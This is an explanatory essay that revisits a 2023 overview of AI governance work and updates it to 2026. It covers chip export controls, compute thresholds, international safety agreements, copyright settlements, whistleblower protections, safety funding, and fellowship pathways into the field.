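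Policy under Trump has been less consistent. In May 2025 his administration cancelled a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. The Commerce Department began reviewing such exports case by case in January 2026. These changes let China buy some of the capability that the 2022 rules, which constructive praised, were meant to deny it.

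The controls have had mixed results. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to get around the first rules. But DeepSeek's founder said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they didn't keep those developers from coming close to the American ones.

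A more basic difficulty is that models at the frontier can fall below the threshold California set to identify them. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) mentions a clarification that the count includes the later stages of training.

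According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that relying on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, the threshold the EU already uses.

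David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. Lawmakers can address this by exempting companies with low revenue, as California does for its strictest duties. Sacks also said the threshold was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakens this objection, since many leading models are evidently much closer to 10^25 than Sacks said.

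How hard it is to deny chips to rivals depends partly on the size of the training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At $30,000 each, the chips cost nearly $1 billion. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips for the same period, at a cost of about $100 million. Many more companies and governments can afford the smaller cluster, and it is much easier to hide.

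backslashN therefore thinks the disclosure is bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring computing power. One such plan would let companies publish their algorithms safely because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. That works only if clusters too small for inspectors to notice are also too small to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26.

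Companies also need chips to run many experiments before the final training run, and then to run the finished model for millions of users. McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research. Export controls can therefore still slow a rival's research, even if they can't prevent it from gaining a given capability for long. The first step of constructive's argument is true of the best models at any given time, but it becomes less true of models at a fixed level of danger each year, as algorithms improve.

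Companies are considering other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Loss also lacks the main advantage of chips, which is that an inspector can find a data centre from outside without relying on the company's own figures.

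### International agreements

Constructive thought that agreements between countries were notoriously difficult to reach but probably necessary. The post's only two examples are a campaign to ban autonomous weapons and Oliver Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), from Rethink Priorities. Guest examined an agreement under which countries would prohibit large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI, and would check each other's compliance.

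A commenter listed as anonymous supplied much of what was missing, and constructive added a link to the comment. OpenAI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Such an agency would check what companies and countries do. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others preferred the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Under that model, countries would do the research themselves in one place. The commenter had also written a paper with Maas and Luke Kemp that recommended a modular treaty, in which states can agree on separate parts.

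The comment mentioned a coming summit on AI safety. Britain held it at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused less on safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. The United States signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit a year later, but it is voluntary, like the earlier ones. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. It deals with human rights and democracy, and lets states exempt national security.

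The United States and China held talks on AI in September and November 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded the agreement in their written accounts. It is easier to hold either side to a narrow written commitment like this than to a leader's remarks after a meeting.

Governments are still proposing an international inspector for AI. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, to create a body that would monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Both bodies would have little to inspect unless the United States and China cooperated.

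### Training data and whistleblowers

Near the end of the post, constructive named two areas in which they wanted more work. The first is data governance. Developers train models on huge amounts of material from the internet, and in 2023 it was unclear how much of this was legal. Constructive pointed out that lawsuits, such as those by artists against the makers of image generators, could make companies liable and restrict the data they use.

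The leading settlement so far came from a lawsuit by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It raised $13 billion from investors in the same month it announced the settlement. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, but it suggests that lawsuits may change how companies obtain data more than how much they train on. In Europe, the summaries of training data required by the AI Act could help authors tell whether a company used their work.

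The second area is whistleblowing. Constructive suggested bounties for people who speak out about irresponsible decisions at AI companies or in governments. The best-known case began in May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements had also made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations. The regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of large fines that result from their reports, but only for breaches of financial law.

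California's SB 53 now protects employees of frontier model developers from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger, if their work involves managing critical safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection doesn't cover staff at companies that have never trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers nationwide and let those who face retaliation recover double their lost pay. In the EU, whistleblowers can use confidential tools to report breaches of the AI Act, according to OPI, the Greek copyright organisation. None of these measures includes the bounty that constructive had in mind.

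## Field-building, the career path and use by newcomers

Field-building, the last category in *A summary of current work in AI governance*, covers grantmaking, media campaigns, outreach, and finding and training talent. In the part on talent, constructive sets out a path into the field for newcomers.

### Who pays for the work

In 2023 constructive wrote that private philanthropy funded most AI governance work, so the major funders' decisions had an outsized effect on it. The post names three funders: Open Philanthropy, EA Funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

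Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has since grown far beyond the other two. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In 2017, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient is its main funder.)

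*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each funder gives, mostly from public information. These are the five largest by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
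| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The 2025 estimate for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure, probably because the estimate covers a wider range of grants. Including the smaller funders, the total for 2025 is roughly $550 million. Some of that money may be counted twice, since funders also give through one another.

The British and American government institutes that test advanced models now have about $100 million a year between them, less than a fifth of what philanthropists gave in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030, according to the science ministry, DSIT (2025). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got $10 million in the last budget, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Trump administration wants to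 raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). A House committee has also approved a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

This comparison overstates philanthropic spending on governance, because much of the philanthropic money pays for technical research. It also understates government spending, because the two institutes are only a small part of it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Only part of that concerns AI chips, but chip controls are central to constructive's map, so the bureau's work should count.

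The claim about philanthropy therefore probably still holds for work aimed mainly at extreme risks. It is doubtful for AI governance in the broad sense of all the laws and institutions that shape AI, and it may already have been doubtful in 2023.

Constructive's point about the influence of major funders has held up better. Coefficient probably provided well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

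The field's next large source of funding may be wealth from the AI companies. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies are public. Organisations that scrutinise AI companies could then depend on donors whose wealth rises with those companies' share prices. The 2023 post doesn't discuss this conflict of interest.

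Philanthropy and government also depend on each other. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive argues that donors can pay for technical experts before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire them. This has already happened to some extent, since many of the people who joined government AI safety institutes had trained in donor-funded fellowships or research programmes.

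### Campaigns and outreach

The post's section on media campaigns refers to two public statements from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the second statement, which was easier for them because it didn't ask them to do anything specific.

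Neither achieved much directly as a policy proposal, but Constructive lists both as field-building, and they did better by that standard. The post partly credits the open letter with bringing AI governance into public debate, where it had hardly featured before.

On outreach, constructive quotes GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, who wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an isolated island. The post's examples are events run by the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and CSER, a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk. Newer efforts include The Curve, a conference, and the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and supports their work in newsrooms.

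### The path into a job

Constructive describes the main route into AI governance in four steps. Most of the programmes still exist, but several have changed names or owners.

| Step | In the 2023 post | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A reading group, or BlueDot Impact's 12-week governance course | BlueDot's Frontier AI Governance course |
| Summer programme | ERA, CHERI or SERI | ERA; Pivotal (formerly CHERI); MATS (which began at SERI) |
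| Longer fellowship | EU Tech Policy Fellowship, GovAI, or Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship | Talos Fellowship, GovAI, Horizon Fellowship |
| Job | Academia, industry, a think tank or government | The same |

The first step has become shorter. According to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, the current course is free and takes about 40 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units combines reading and exercises with a two-hour small-group discussion. Applicants don't need a technical background.

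Introductory courses are also much easier to get into than fellowships. In March 2025 BlueDot's governance course was accepting 47 percent of applicants. MATS, a research fellowship, accepts 4 to 7 percent, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. MATS mostly trains technical researchers, so it only partly replaces the summer programmes constructive had in mind.

Policy fellowships are scarce. Gertler, writing for 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. One round of a three-month policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew thousands of applications, while the institute heard from only a few qualified people when it was looking for someone to help run the fellowship. A newcomer with organisational skills may therefore have better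 chances in field-building, which constructive's four steps leave out, than in policy research.

Some people follow the path almost exactly. In Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Catherine describes joining an effective altruism group at Oxford, spending a summer at ERA (then called CERI), and going on to a GovAI fellowship, which she found even more helpful than ERA. She applied to Open Philanthropy as she was graduating. Marius, who founded Apollo Research, took quite a different route. He started with a book someone handed him in his first week at university, went on to a PhD in machine learning, and paused it to join MATS. He then started Apollo because he thought nobody was testing models for deception.

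### Whether the programmes change careers

Bergal works on the Coefficient team that funds many of these programmes. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers, without being given options. About 60 percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Gertler reports the result as "over 60%" and uses it to argue that field-building works.

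University groups came first at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent, effective altruism conferences at 12 percent, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk, at 11 percent.

Respondents named the programmes on constructive's path much less often. Six people named SERI MATS and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, from which BlueDot's later courses developed. ERA, CHERI and GovAI don't appear in Bergal's table of common answers. Many of these programmes were young in 2023, so few respondents could have attended them early in their careers. Even so, the survey is much better evidence for university groups and career advice than for the path.

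The survey also can't show what would have happened without the programmes. Coefficient surveyed people who were already in the field or close to it, so it missed those who attended a university group and then went into something else. Respondents can sincerely name a programme as important even if they would have ended up in the same job without it. One former GovAI fellow whom Bergal quotes would probably have found a way into AI governance "regardless", but thinks the fellowship and a grant made this happen much faster. Coefficient also ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

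Gertler tries to estimate the effect of BlueDot's courses, which have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. He reasons that if the courses made each of these people around 10 percent more likely to join the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The estimate is weak because the 10 percent is an assumption. The same calculation gives about 10 careers at 1 percent and about 300 at 30 percent. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds in a footnote that some alumni will leave the field and others will join later.

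High success rates among graduates don't settle the question either. MATS reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants can choose people who would have done well anyway. A better test would compare applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out. If both groups joined the field at similar rates, the programme would mainly have been good at spotting talent.

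People also disagree about which careers count as a success. The survey's respondents included employees of AI companies, and one person in Bergal's examples joined OpenAI after leading a student safety group at Harvard. Some critics think the AI safety field has done more harm than good, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. In their view, a programme that brings more people into the field could make things worse. Gertler thinks harmful outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but admits it is hard to survey the people who never get involved.

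### How readers used the post

The post was itself a piece of field-building. It urged readers to apply for BlueDot's governance course by 25 June 2023, eight days after the post appeared, and referred anyone seriously considering the field to 80,000 Hours for advice.

The post also appears on a reading list, Mitchell Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, which has eight weeks of core reading followed by a project track on field-building. The post is in week 9, which covers what field-building is and what the field of AI governance consists of. The same week includes Clarke's overview, a toolkit for funders and an article on lessons from public health. Reynolds credits the post to "Anonymous". The eight core weeks match the topics in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*, but BlueDot's outline calls the ninth unit only "Projects", so the field-building list may have been Reynolds's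 own addition.

In early 2024, two members of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), Jaime and Teun, compiled a long list of possible governance projects, mainly from other people's posts. They cite constructive's post as the source of seven:

- a plan or workshops to raise awareness and bring people and funding into the field
- a legal analysis of which data developers may use for training
- a system of bounties and protection for whistleblowers
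- a study of the main sources of existential risk from AI
- an analysis of China's AI capabilities
- a post on military interest in AI
- a study of how the field will change as more interest groups join

Most of these ideas come from places where the post's author, constructive, called a question unsolved or asked for more work, but the first only turns the post's definition of field-building into a task. Jaime and Teun spent less than 30 hours on the list and didn't check what others had already done. The list shows that the post gave people ideas, but not that anyone carried them out.

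Both uses came within a year of publication. The LessWrong moderator questioned how long *A summary of current work in AI governance* would stay interesting. That doubt was reasonable for the details, which dated quickly, but the open questions have stayed relevant for longer.

### How good a guide it was

Constructive warned of a bias toward GovAI, which can be checked by counting. Of the 13 works or projects in the strategy section, three carry GovAI's name and three carry Rethink Priorities' name. In the section on companies, GovAI's name is on three of the 12 works listed under corporate structures, evals, standards and publication norms, and in the section on governments it is on none. GovAI is therefore prominent but far from dominant, although the count misses work by people with ties to GovAI that the post lists without its name.

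The post has a wider bias that its disclaimer doesn't mention. Most of the research it lists comes from a small network of British and American organisations, many of which received money from Open Philanthropy. It lists no work by trade unions or civil rights groups. A newcomer could easily conclude that the field consists only of people worried about existential risk.

One commenter, Antoine, felt the public's voice was missing from the post. He wanted citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on AI governance, which his own project, We, the Internet, promotes. The post does include the public, but as people for researchers to survey and campaigns to persuade. Deliberation could add something polls can't, because participants hear evidence and discuss it before giving an opinion. But a citizens' panel has little influence unless a government or company has agreed to act on its advice.

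The post also explains little about the concrete practices involved in each area of work, a gap that *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024) notes was common in earlier overviews. A reader learns that people work on standards or evals, but would need another source to learn what an evaluator or a standards committee does day to day.

### A larger and broader field

Near the end of the post, constructive predicted that AI governance would become much broader as AI affected jobs, information and important decisions. More interest groups would join the debate, and it would be harder to tell what motivated each of them.

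The field has grown, but the available numbers count different groups of people. Clarke's guess of around 60 people in 2022 covered only governance work with a long-term motive. Gertler writes that over a thousand people were working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI by 2025, a figure that includes technical researchers. Dividing one number by the other would greatly exaggerate the growth.

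Stephen McAleese, whose counts 80,000 Hours uses, offers a fairer comparison. He estimated that about 100 people did non-technical AI safety work in 2022 and about 500 in 2025, though his category still includes field-builders and others who don't work on governance. By BlueDot's figure, its alumni alone would make up almost the whole field of 2025, so even the newer totals may be too low for 2026, or BlueDot may use a looser definition.

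None of these counts fully captures the new arrivals constructive had in mind, many of whom don't think of themselves as working on AI safety. The AI Security Institute, just one government body in one country, has more than 100 technical staff. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project that began publishing its map in 2026, covers unions, creative guilds, investors, chip companies, civil rights groups and congressional offices as well as safety organisations. The prediction was right about breadth. The harder question of motives now matters in practice too, because the OpenAI Foundation is about to become one of the largest funders of AI safety.

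That map is a good place to start for a newcomer who wants to know who is trying to influence American policy and where those people disagree. It is still a test version, so its entries need checking. For organisations, courses and communities concerned with AI safety, the map at AISafety.com is more useful, and it is not limited to the United States. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is useful for someone who already has a project and needs money, because it shows which funders accept applications. Its compilers intend to update it regularly.
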